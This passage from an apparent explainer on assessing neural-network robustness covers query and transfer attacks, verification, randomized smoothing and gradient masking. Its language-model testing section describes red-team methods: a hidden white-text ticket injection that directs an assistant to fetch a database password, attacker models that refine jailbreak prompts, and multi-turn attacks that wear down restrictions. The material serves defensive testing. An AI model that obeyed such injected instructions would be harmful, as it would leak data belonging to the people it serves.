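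Attacks that use only queries can also succeed with partial information about the gradient. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that an attack succeeds more than 70% of the time if it gets the signs right for the largest 20–30% of the gradient components. Their attack derives its first direction from the frequencies in the image, which uses no queries, and it beat earlier label-only attacks most clearly when queries were scarce.

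A claim of robustness to query-based attacks must state a query budget as well as a perturbation budget. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) includes both in its definition of an attack, which must find an adversarial example within ε using at most n queries. A model that withstands 1,000 queries may fail after 10,000, and a better attack may succeed within 1,000.

### Attacking a stand-in

A surrogate model is a stand-in for the real model whose parameters the tester can read. The tester can use a public model that does the same task, or send inputs to the real model and train a new network on its outputs. The tester then uses PGD or another white-box attack to find adversarial examples for the surrogate, and tries each one on the real model with a single query.

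The surrogate does not have to match the model exactly. Suppose a tester's copy of the small scorer has the weights 1.5, −0.5 and 1.2. All three are wrong, but their signs are right, so the fast gradient sign method changes the input just as it would with the true weights. If the copy had +0.5 for x₂, the attack would lower x₂ instead of raising it. With ε = 0.25, the real score at (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) would then fall only from 0.8 to 0.3, and the answer would stay "yes".

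In the ZOO experiments, Chen and colleagues compared surrogate attacks with direct attacks on small images. They gave the surrogate the same architecture as the target, an advantage a real outsider might lack, and started its training from 150 images. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | MNIST, any wrong answer | MNIST, chosen answer | CIFAR-10, any wrong answer | CIFAR-10, chosen answer |
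|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ZOO, using scores | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Surrogate, fast gradient sign | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Surrogate, Carlini–Wagner | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |

The fast gradient sign attack often did better here because it made much larger changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, which can easily be too small to fool another model. Surrogates can do far better than these figures suggest when several are attacked at once, and Brendel and colleagues report that such attacks have reached success rates of up to 100% in some settings.

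Vassilev and colleagues link transfer to different models learning overlapping boundaries for the same task. They name the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity as the main factors in whether an attack transfers. A poor match between surrogate and target can make an attack fail. Liu and colleagues note that success drops considerably when attacks transfer between convolutional networks, which use sliding filters, and transformers. Xu and colleagues combine transfer with queries, using surrogates' gradients to make a first guess at the attack direction and correcting it with queries to the target. They report better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks.

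A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the surrogate may have different faults from the target. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes a defended model that lost almost no accuracy to a transfer attack, although a stronger attack could fool it on every image.

A successful transfer proves a fault, and it can also show that an attacker with modest means could find it. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software-security non-profit, gives the example of a model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester assumes that nobody can steal the parameters, and a search by queries finds nothing harmful. No similar model is available, but a database of horse pictures with ages is, and the likely attackers include a machine-learning expert with several days to spare.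 The tester therefore trains a surrogate on the database and attacks it with PGD. One of the resulting images causes unacceptable harm when used on the real model, so the model fails the test. Vassilev and colleagues describe a real case in which researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's email protection and used what they learned from it to get past the original system.

### Tests that need no attack

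Queries are enough to run a test with random corruptions, like Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. They are also enough for an exhaustive search if the set of possible changes is small. ETSI gives the example of rotating and shifting an image, which takes only three numbers: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. With ten values of each, a tester can try all 1,000 combinations and find the one the model handles worst.

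Security tests should include simple changes because real attackers use them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring the images rather than by running an optimisation.

All these tests require someone to know the right answer. Metamorphic testing instead checks a relation that must hold between outputs. ETSI illustrates this with the sine function. A tester may not know the sine of 1.37, but a program that gives different values for sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) has a fault. For the small scorer, adding the same amount to x₂ and x₃ must leave the score unchanged, since their weights are −1 and 1. A bank could check that raising an applicant's income, with everything else the same, never lowers a credit score.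 The tester can apply such a relation to thousands of unlabelled inputs.

The hard part is finding valid relations. Mirroring a photograph of a cat does not change what it shows, but mirroring a road sign may reverse the direction it points. If two outputs violate a valid relation, at least one is wrong, though the tester may not know which. Both outputs can also be wrong when they satisfy the relation. For example, a classifier that called every picture a cat would pass every test based on mirroring.

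Differential testing compares the model with a reference model that does the same job and treats each disagreement as a possible fault. ETSI warns that the reference model also has errors, which cause both false alarms and missed faults. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers are each wrong on 5% of inputs, independently of each other. They disagree on 9.5% of inputs, and in half of those cases the reference model is wrong. Both are wrong on another 0.25%, and the test misses these faults because the models agree. Models that learned from similar data probably share many more mistakes than this, for the same reasons that attacks transfer between them, so a very different reference model makes a better check.

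### Testing a language model through prompts

The simplest test of a language model is a fixed set of prompts. OWASP recommends starting with known attacks, adapting them to the product, and pairing each with a way to detect success. For a prompt requesting John's phone number, the detector might look for any series of digits. This is easy to automate but crude, since it would also count an invented number or the year in a refusal. Checking what the system did is often more reliable than searching its text. For a support system, OWASP suggests a ticket with white text on a white background that instructs the assistant to find the database password. The detector then checks for a password lookup followed by any action that sends data out.

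A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as developers train against it, so testers also have a second language model write attacks. That model proposes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge, often a third model, grades the answer. The attacking model repeatedly revises its prompt based on the grade. This is trial and error, like Square Attack, but with a grade instead of a class score. If the interface returns token probabilities, the tester can use a finer signal, such as how likely the target is to begin its answer by agreeing. If the judge rewards text that merely sounds dangerous, the attacking model will learn to elicit such text, so people need to check a sample of the attacks graded as successful.

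In human red-teaming, people try to make the system fail, and they can use knowledge that a general prompt set does not include. In OWASP's example of a car dealership's chatbot, a quoted price may be a harmful output, because a customer might hold the dealer to it. People can also build up an attack over a long conversation. OWASP advises testing single prompts and conversations separately, because a restriction that holds in the first turn may fail by the tenth. Red-teamers can prove that a fault exists, but they choose prompts that are likely to succeed, so their success rate does not estimate how often ordinary users will encounter the fault.

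### What distorts a test by queries

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same attack prompt can fail once and succeed later. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 2% of the time, a tester who tries it once has a 2% chance of seeing that answer, while one who tries it a hundred times has an 87% chance. An attacker can also try a hundred times. OWASP therefore recommends repeated runs and asks testers of AI agents to report a success rate instead of a single pass or fail.

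Randomness or rounding in a classifier's outputs can spoil a gradient estimate, which has the same effect as gradient masking. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes a defence that multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number, which leaves the top answer unchanged but makes the scores jump from one query to the next. A tester comparing two nearby points on the small scorer, with true scores of 0.82 and 0.78, could easily receive a higher score for the second point than for the first. If the scorer instead returned probabilities rounded to two decimal places, scores of 0.798 and 0.802 would both appear as a probability of 0.69, and the estimated slope would be zero.

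Label-only attacks avoid this problem because they do not use the scores. Brendel and colleagues argued in 2017 that this would help them withstand common defences better. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), which proposes another defence, calls attacks that use scores generally stronger and harder to defend against. Both can be right, because scores give more information per query than labels unless a defence distorts them, in which case they can mislead the tester. A tester who suspects such a defence should run both kinds of attack.

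A rate limit sets the minimum time a test takes. At one query per second, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take almost two weeks for one image and 38 years for a thousand. Such a limit may stop an attacker too, but an attacker with many accounts could send queries much faster than an assessor with one account. A service may also store recent queries and block users who send many near-copies of the same image. This can delay a test without making the model more robust, and the protection may not last. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a defence that tracks queries like this, detected none of their attacks.

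If a filter blocks a prompt before it reaches the language model, the tester doesn't learn how the model would have answered. OWASP recommends sending attacks through the whole system, with the filters, prompts, tools and model version used in production. This is the right way to judge the product, but it can miss a fault in the model that may appear when another company uses the model with a weaker filter. Testing with and without the filters distinguishes the model's behavior from the filters' effects, but an outsider can do this only if the developer agrees to switch the filters off.

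### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester sends n random queries and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 clean queries the bound is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean queries. One failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%.

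The bound holds only if the queries are independent and resemble real use, and if the tester recognises every failure. A detector that catches half of the failures doubles the bound to 6/n. If the 3,000 queries are 100 prompts sent 30 times each, the tester has sampled only 100 prompts, and up to 3% of all prompts could still cause a failure within 30 tries.

Even a valid bound does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses. In the earlier example at (1, 2, 1), where the small scorer's score is 1, random noise within a budget of 0.3 flipped the answer about once in 324 tries, while an attacker who knew the signs of the weights could flip it every time. A backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase would almost certainly go undetected in three million ordinary queries.

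The tester cannot apply the formula to the steps of an attack either. If Square Attack fails after 10,000 queries on one image, 3/10,000 has no meaning, because those queries are not a random sample. The formula does work across images. If the attack fails on all 3,000 randomly chosen images, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the same attack, with the same budgets, would succeed on at most 0.1% of similar images. A stronger attack might still succeed on most of them. Random queries can support a guarantee against attackers in randomized smoothing, where the deployed model itself adds noise to many copies of each input and returns the most common answer.

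## When can robustness be proved, and what access does a proof need?

In its usual form, a claim of robustness at an input x is that no input within ε of x changes the model's answer:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the answer and ‖x′ − x‖ is the chosen distance. One counterexample disproves the claim, but a failed attack does not prove it, because the attack tried only some of the inputs within ε.

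An annual competition for verifiers, programs that try to prove such claims, tests this point. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60 problems containing counterexamples that the designers hid from projected gradient descent. A simple entrant that searched with that attack found none, while the winning verifier, which searches more systematically, found 45. Counterexamples in ordinary networks are seldom so hard to find. On 200 problems about CIFAR-100 image classifiers, each tool found 33.

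### A proof on two units

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

y = h₂ − h₁ − 0.1

ReLU is the function max(0, z). The network outputs "yes" when y is positive. At (0.5, 0.2), h₁ is 0.3, h₂ is 0.7 and y is 0.3, so the output is "yes". Does it stay "yes" for every change of up to 0.1 in each input?

Interval arithmetic replaces every number with its lowest and highest possible values. Here x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so h₁ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and h₂ between 0.5 and 0.9. The lowest y combines the smallest h₂ with the largest h₁, which gives 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1. The highest is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7. Since this range includes negative numbers, the calculation does not prove robustness.

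That lowest value cannot occur, however. The smallest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.4 and the largest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.6. A better method keeps track of how the units depend on the same inputs. Both sums stay positive throughout the allowed range, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.1 = 2x₂ − 0.1

The score lies between 0.1 and 0.5, which proves that the answer is always "yes". The formula also gives the exact limit on ε. The score reaches zero when x₂ falls to 0.05, so the answer stays "yes" for every ε below 0.15.

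Interval arithmetic always produces a range that contains every output the network can produce, but the range may also include impossible ones, and this excess tends to grow from layer to layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this kind can therefore make "stupid mistakes", although they work well in practice.

### When a unit can switch on or off

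The proof above was easy because neither unit could switch between zero and a positive value. Suppose the starting point is (0.2, 0.2) and ε is 0.12. Then x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −0.24 to 0.24, so the first unit's output may be zero or positive, and no single linear formula describes it across that range.

A verifier can enclose the unit between straight lines instead. For any z in this range, max(0, z) is at most 0.5z + 0.12. Putting that line in place of h₁ gives

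y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.22

The right-hand side is lowest at (0.08, 0.08), where it equals −0.06. This linear bound is tighter than the −0.18 from interval arithmetic, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness. The possible failure is a false alarm, because the real h₁ at that point is 0, while the line allows it to be 0.12.

Splitting the problem into two cases shows that the answer is "yes". If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.06. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.1, which is also at least 0.06.

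An incomplete verifier, such as one that uses only interval or linear bounds, stops and returns "unknown" when its bound is too loose. Given enough time, a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample. Both should be sound, meaning they never report a proof of something false. Completeness is difficult because the number of cases can double with every unit that might switch. Ten units give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, describe the problem as NP-complete, so no known method avoids this growth in the worst case.

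Complete verifiers differ in how they handle the cases. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and determines whether they can all hold at once. The tester uses it to search for an allowed input that makes y zero or negative. If none exists, the property is proved. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, adapted this approach to ReLU networks. It repeatedly adjusted values that broke the ReLU rule and split a unit into two cases only when those adjustments failed.

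A mixed-integer solver gives each unit that might switch a variable a, which must be 0 or 1. With z = x₁ − x₂, the conditions for the first unit are:

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z, h₁ ≤ 0.24a, h₁ ≤ z + 0.24(1 − a)

The constraints force h₁ = z when a is 1 and h₁ = 0 when a is 0. The solver usually begins by allowing fractional values of a, which makes the problem easy to solve but the bounds loose. At z = 0, for instance, a = 0.5 allows h₁ to reach 0.12, as the straight line did.

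The fastest current verifiers use branch and bound. They compute linear bounds for the whole problem, split a unit or an input range if the bounds are too loose, and compute new bounds for each part. They discard a part once they have proved it safe, so they may need to check only a few of the possible cases. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition every year from 2021 to 2026, runs these calculations on a GPU. The α refers to slopes in the linear bounds, which the program tunes by gradient ascent, and the β to terms that add each split's conditions to the bounds. Zhou and colleagues extended it with linear constraints that remove parts of the input region that need no further search.

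### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP 2026 had thirteen entrants and 3,373 problems in its main track. Each ran on one rented machine, with at most one GPU, and most sets of problems had a total time limit of six hours. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
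|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
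| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Results on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units each, show how much the methods have improved. Reluplex took anywhere from seconds to days per problem and did not finish some. In 2026, three entrants each solved all 186 problems within the limit of just under two minutes per problem.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property for it. If the input change is small enough, most units cannot switch on or off, so the verifier does not need to split them. The VGG-16 problems ranged from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input numbers. Square Attack typically fooled a VGG-16 classifier with a single query at a budget of about 13/255, so the changes in these proofs must be much smaller or confined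 to fewer pixels.

Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) write in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard programs for computing bounds keep all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one accelerator. Their method splits these across several accelerators, using techniques from training large models. This eases the memory limit but does not reduce the number of cases to check.

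Developers can make proofs easier by training a network to keep its bounds tight, but this greatly reduces accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves no change within ε can cause it to misclassify. Ladner and colleagues report on some of the best such networks, each tested on 10,000 images with up to 1,000 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, one network had 57.19% accuracy on unchanged images and 35.49% certified accuracy. The verifier ran out of time on 1.34% of the images, so more computation could raise certified accuracy to at most 36.83%. At 2/255, a network of the same design had 83.54% accuracy on unchanged images and 66.04% certified accuracy.

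By comparison, the RobustBench leader's robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255 comes from failed attacks, not proofs. Networks trained only to resist attacks usually have many more units that can switch, which makes them harder to verify. An assessor may therefore have to choose between a network that withstood strong attacks on three-quarters of the images and one proved robust on about a third.

Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen entrants gave at least one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one such result. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They cannot yet check most proofs this way, and they name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

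Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verifiers model the network using exact real arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds at every step, so an input very close to the boundary between two answers may get a different answer on different hardware. A proof about the original network also does not automatically cover a compressed version with rounded weights, so the assessor needs to verify the version that the developer deploys.

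### How far proofs reach for transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to verify than the networks above. An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain activations by fixed weights. A transformer's attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others, also multiply uncertain activations by one another. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, one linear upper bound on their product is qk ≤ q − k + 1. This bound is exact at q = k = 1, but at q = 1 and k = −1 it is 3, while the product is −1. Another bound, qk ≤ −q + k + 1, is exact at q = 1 and k = −1 but too high by 4 at q = −1 and k = 1.

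The best bound at each point is whichever of two planes is lower, but the combined bound is not a plane. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) rewrite this combined bound with a ReLU, so that existing methods for ReLU can find a good linear bound. This gave more precise results than the leading earlier method on most of 1,400 tasks. All ten test models were small and judged whether a text is positive or negative. They describe transformer verification as still "at a very early stage".

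The vision transformers in VNN-COMP are also small, with two or three layers and about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties at ε = 1/255. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but this needs confirmation because ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems. The designers had also removed problems for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a faulty verifier that always returned "proved" could get a perfect score.

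The largest language models with anything close to a proof are versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the version with 124 million parameters. They tested whether an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, keeps its main focus on the same token when the numbers representing the text change slightly. Earlier research had given two heads the same role, spotting repeated names. When the numbers could change by up to 0.0005, one head provably kept its focus in all 60 test sentences, and the other provably did so in only one.

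For the first layer, this result follows from a formula. For the whole model, Zhang and colleagues estimate the error by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks of two models, but these certificates are not strict proofs. The calculation took about 45 minutes per example for a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters.

### What a proof needs to see

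Every bound in the two-unit proof used the network's weights. An assessor who wants this kind of proof therefore needs the architecture and parameters, or needs the developer to run the verifier. If the developer runs it, the assessor also needs a way to confirm that the verified model is the one deployed.

Queries alone cannot prove robustness, because another network could give the same outputs on every input tried and fail on an input between them. SobolBox, a VNN-COMP entrant, uses only queries. It samples the allowed region, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as proved if no output in that range would violate it. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound, because the true range may be wider than the one it finds. SobolBox reported 115 proofs on ACAS Xu without an error, but gave two wrong results on a set of 21 problems about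 image generators.

A tester could prove robustness from a single query if they knew how fast the score can change. If a network has a Lipschitz constant K, moving the input by a distance d changes the score by at most K × d. In the two-unit network, an L∞ change of d alters each sum by at most 2d and therefore y by at most 4d, so K = 4 is valid. At (0.5, 0.2), where y is 0.3, the answer stays the same for any change below 0.3/4 = 0.075. The smallest valid constant is 2, which gives the exact limit of 0.15. Multiplying the constants of each layer is a quick way to find a valid K, but even this requires the weights, and in a deep network the result can be far too large.

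CLEVER, a score that Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses samples to estimate the Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope in a region around the input. It measures the gradient at many random points in the region, records the steepest slope in each batch, and fits a statistical distribution to these maxima to estimate the constant. Dividing the right class's lead over another class by this constant gives an estimated distance to the nearest failure. CLEVER needs only gradients, so it can handle larger networks than a complete verifier can.

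A CLEVER score is not a certificate, because the samples may all miss a small, steep region. Gradient masking can also make the score very wrong. Suppose a model begins by rounding each input number to the nearest tenth. Its gradient is zero at almost every point, so CLEVER would estimate that no change can cause a failure. But a tiny change in an input, from 0.249 to 0.251, raises the rounded value from 0.2 to 0.3 and may flip the answer.

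### Randomized smoothing

It is possible to get a genuine certificate from queries alone by changing the model. Randomized smoothing, which takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input, turns the original model into a new one, the smoothed classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for normally distributed noise. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that the original model gives the top answer on a noisy copy, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

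R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

for any p above one half. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is about 0.32.

The guarantee works because moving the input a small distance moves the cloud of noisy copies with it, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Suppose the top answer has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ. After a shift of d, that answer still has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), even for the worst possible original model, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.81 after a shift of 0.1, and can fall to one half only after a shift of 0.32. The bound does not depend on the model's architecture or weights.

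The tester has to estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower bound. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the top answer, p is at least about 0.883 with 95% confidence, and the radius drops to about 0.30. If 3,000 copies all get the same answer, the 3/n bound puts p at 0.999 or more, and the radius is 0.77. Doubling that radius with the same noise would take over nine billion queries, all with the same answer. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the images harder to classify.

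An outside assessor who can only query the model can calculate a certificate, but it covers the assessor's smoothed version of the model, not the product the public uses. For the certificate to cover the product, the developer has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the model many times for each answer. The developer usually must also train the original model on noisy images, because an ordinary classifier performs poorly on them. Noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 typically shifts a colour value by about 64 of the 255 steps.

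Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence had proved feasible on ImageNet. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, a change of that size spread evenly over all the colour values would move each by only a third of a brightness step. An attacker who concentrates the change on one colour value could move that value by half its range. Certification with normally distributed noise covers only this L2 ball, though *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to regions of other shapes and a line of negative results about the method.

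### How ISO/IEC 24029 sorts the methods

The main international standards on this subject are the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, from the International Organization for Standardization and its electrical counterpart. Part 1 is an overview that ISO (2021) published as a technical report, a document that gives background and sets no requirements. It sorts methods into three groups, which the testing company Nemko summarises as follows:

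- **Statistical methods** use mathematical models and probabilistic tests to measure behaviour under varying conditions. A benchmark of random corruptions belongs here.
- **Formal methods** use mathematical proof to verify a property for all inputs in a defined set, as the verifiers above do.
- **Empirical methods** rely on experiments, simulation and expert judgement to see how the system performs in practice.

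This classification sorts methods by the kind of evidence they produce, not the access they need. Statistical methods can often work from queries, while formal methods usually require the model's weights. Randomized smoothing is both statistical and formal because it applies a proven formula to a probability estimated from a sample.

ISO (2023) published Part 2, on formal methods, as a full international standard. ISO lists Part 3, on statistical methods, as under development, with the vote on the draft closed. In Europe, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1* (2023) adopts the text of Part 1.

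The draft of Part 3, which ISO (2025) circulated for comment, uses formal methods to show that a system keeps its performance under small, local variations. Statistical methods can explore a wider range of conditions. The draft requires developers to specify the disturbances a system should withstand, set and justify thresholds, and then measure the drop in performance for each disturbance separately where possible and for meaningful combinations. It also distinguishes conditions inside the intended domain from those outside. For a system that recognises the German spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it.

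### Do proofs cover the attacks that matter?

Most certificates cover small changes to particular inputs, but real attackers often use other methods. To get past the phishing-page detector described earlier, attackers cropped, masked and blurred their images, and none of these changes has to stay within a small ε. A certificate for one photograph also does not cover another, so the developer has to run the verifier again to get a proof for each new image. Certified accuracy on 10,000 test images only estimates how often a proof would succeed on similar images.

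Researchers have tried to prove robustness to more realistic changes, with mixed results. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, a robot's camera moves or turns while viewing an object. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees.

The competition's tests on sentence classifiers come closer to a real attack. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. But a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not match any real sentence. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

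The objection is even more serious for the GPT-2 certificates. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance from one token to its nearest replacement. A certified region of that size around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt. The certificate can show whether the model's internal behavior is stable, but it does not rule out any attack a user could type.

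A property can also cover much more than small changes to one input. The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers about two aircraft and recommend a turn. One of their properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Other VNN-COMP problems involve checking whether a safety condition for a controller holds in every state it could be in, with two to six numbers describing the state. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends robustness proofs from the neighbourhood of one input to the wider input space.

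A sound certificate of robustness to small changes covers every attack within its limits, including those nobody has invented. Testing with known attacks cannot give this assurance. Defensive distillation, for example, appeared to stop almost every attack until Carlini and Wagner broke it on every image. Certificates can also describe faults. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses randomized smoothing to certify a ball around an adversarial example in which the smoothed classifier always gives the same wrong answer, which shows that the fault covers a whole region rather than a single point.

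Whether a proof can address a real threat depends mostly on whether someone can state the threat mathematically. The verifier needs a region that contains everything the attacker could do and an inequality that separates safe outputs from harmful ones. Engineers can supply both for a collision-avoidance network, but someone attacking a chatbot can write any text, and nobody has an inequality that picks out harmful answers. A developer could instead verify a small classifier that screens the chatbot's inputs, but that proof would not cover how the chatbot responds to text the classifier lets through.

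## Is a test with full knowledge always the stronger one?

An assessor who has a model's parameters can run the model and so answer their own queries. They can therefore use every attack that needs only queries, as well as the attacks that need gradients. If Q is the set of attacks that use only queries, and W is the set of attacks available to someone with the parameters, then W contains all of Q and

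damage from the strongest attack in W ≥ damage from the strongest attack in Q

This inclusion argument compares the strongest attacks that exist, and nobody knows which those are. A tester runs particular attacks, such as PGD from W and Square Attack from Q, and we can't tell from the argument which will do more damage. Suppose PGD leaves a classifier with 60% accuracy and Square Attack leaves it with 50%. The strongest white-box attack must then bring accuracy down to 50% or lower, so it cannot be PGD.

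A tester with the parameters can close this gap by running both kinds of attack on each image and counting a success if either one works. Together, the attacks succeed on at least as many images as the query attack alone, provided that the query attack gets as many queries as it would by itself. If computing time is fixed, the time spent on gradients reduces the time left for queries.

The argument also holds only if white-box access covers the whole system. A chatbot's parameters do not include the filters, hidden instructions and tools around the model in the product. An assessor with only the parameters cannot test how those filters treat a prompt, but an ordinary customer can. The customer still cannot run tests that require the parameters.

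### Gradients that lead nowhere

Gradient masking can make a gradient attack fail on a weak model. Suppose the small scorer, s = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃, first rounds each input to the nearest tenth. This makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. At (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), where the score is 0.8, a tester using PGD could easily conclude that the model withstands a budget of 0.3. A tester who can only query the model could try all eight combinations of moving each input up or down by 0.3. One of them, (0.2, 0.6, −0.2), lowers the score to −0.4 and flips the answer.

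A tester who has the parameters can also recover a useful gradient by running the forward pass with the rounding and the backward pass as if the rounding were absent. This works because a rounded value is close to the original. The resulting slopes are 2, −1 and 1, which lead to the same harmful input in one step. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and used it on defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference.

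"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences whose developers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge, and found that seven masked gradients. Some of the seven used steps with no useful slope, such as rounding. Others changed the input at random, which made any single gradient mostly noise, so the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. A third group passed the input through so many calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks adapted to get around the masking broke six of the seven completely, leaving accuracy of 9% or less, and broke the seventh partly, leaving 55%. The other two defences trained the model on adversarial examples and kept 47% and 15% accuracy, though the limits on how much the attacker could change the input were different.

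The developers of the seven defences had built the models themselves, so they had access to them. But they relied on attacks that failed for reasons unrelated to robustness.

Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes it in classifiers that read marks on ballots. The trained classifiers were often so confident that rounding in the computer's arithmetic turned gradients into zeros, the same problem that Croce and Hein found with cross-entropy. On one network, Auto-PGD did not become steadily more successful as the perturbation budget grew. This showed that the attack was not working properly, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. A modified version of Croce and Hein's ratio loss solved the problem.

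Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a tester can check for:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attack that uses only queries beats one that uses gradients.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- The attack fails on some images even when it may change them without limit.
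- A larger budget does not bring more success.

These signs do not identify every case, so a model that shows none of them may still mask its gradients.

### What it means when a query attack wins

Square Attack does not use gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. Croce and Hein therefore included it in AutoAttack, with 5,000 queries per image, alongside three gradient attacks. One of the models they tested was a CIFAR-10 classifier with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. The gradient attacks left its accuracy at 79.28%, 39.99% and 32.34%, the first of which was no lower than its accuracy on unchanged images. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

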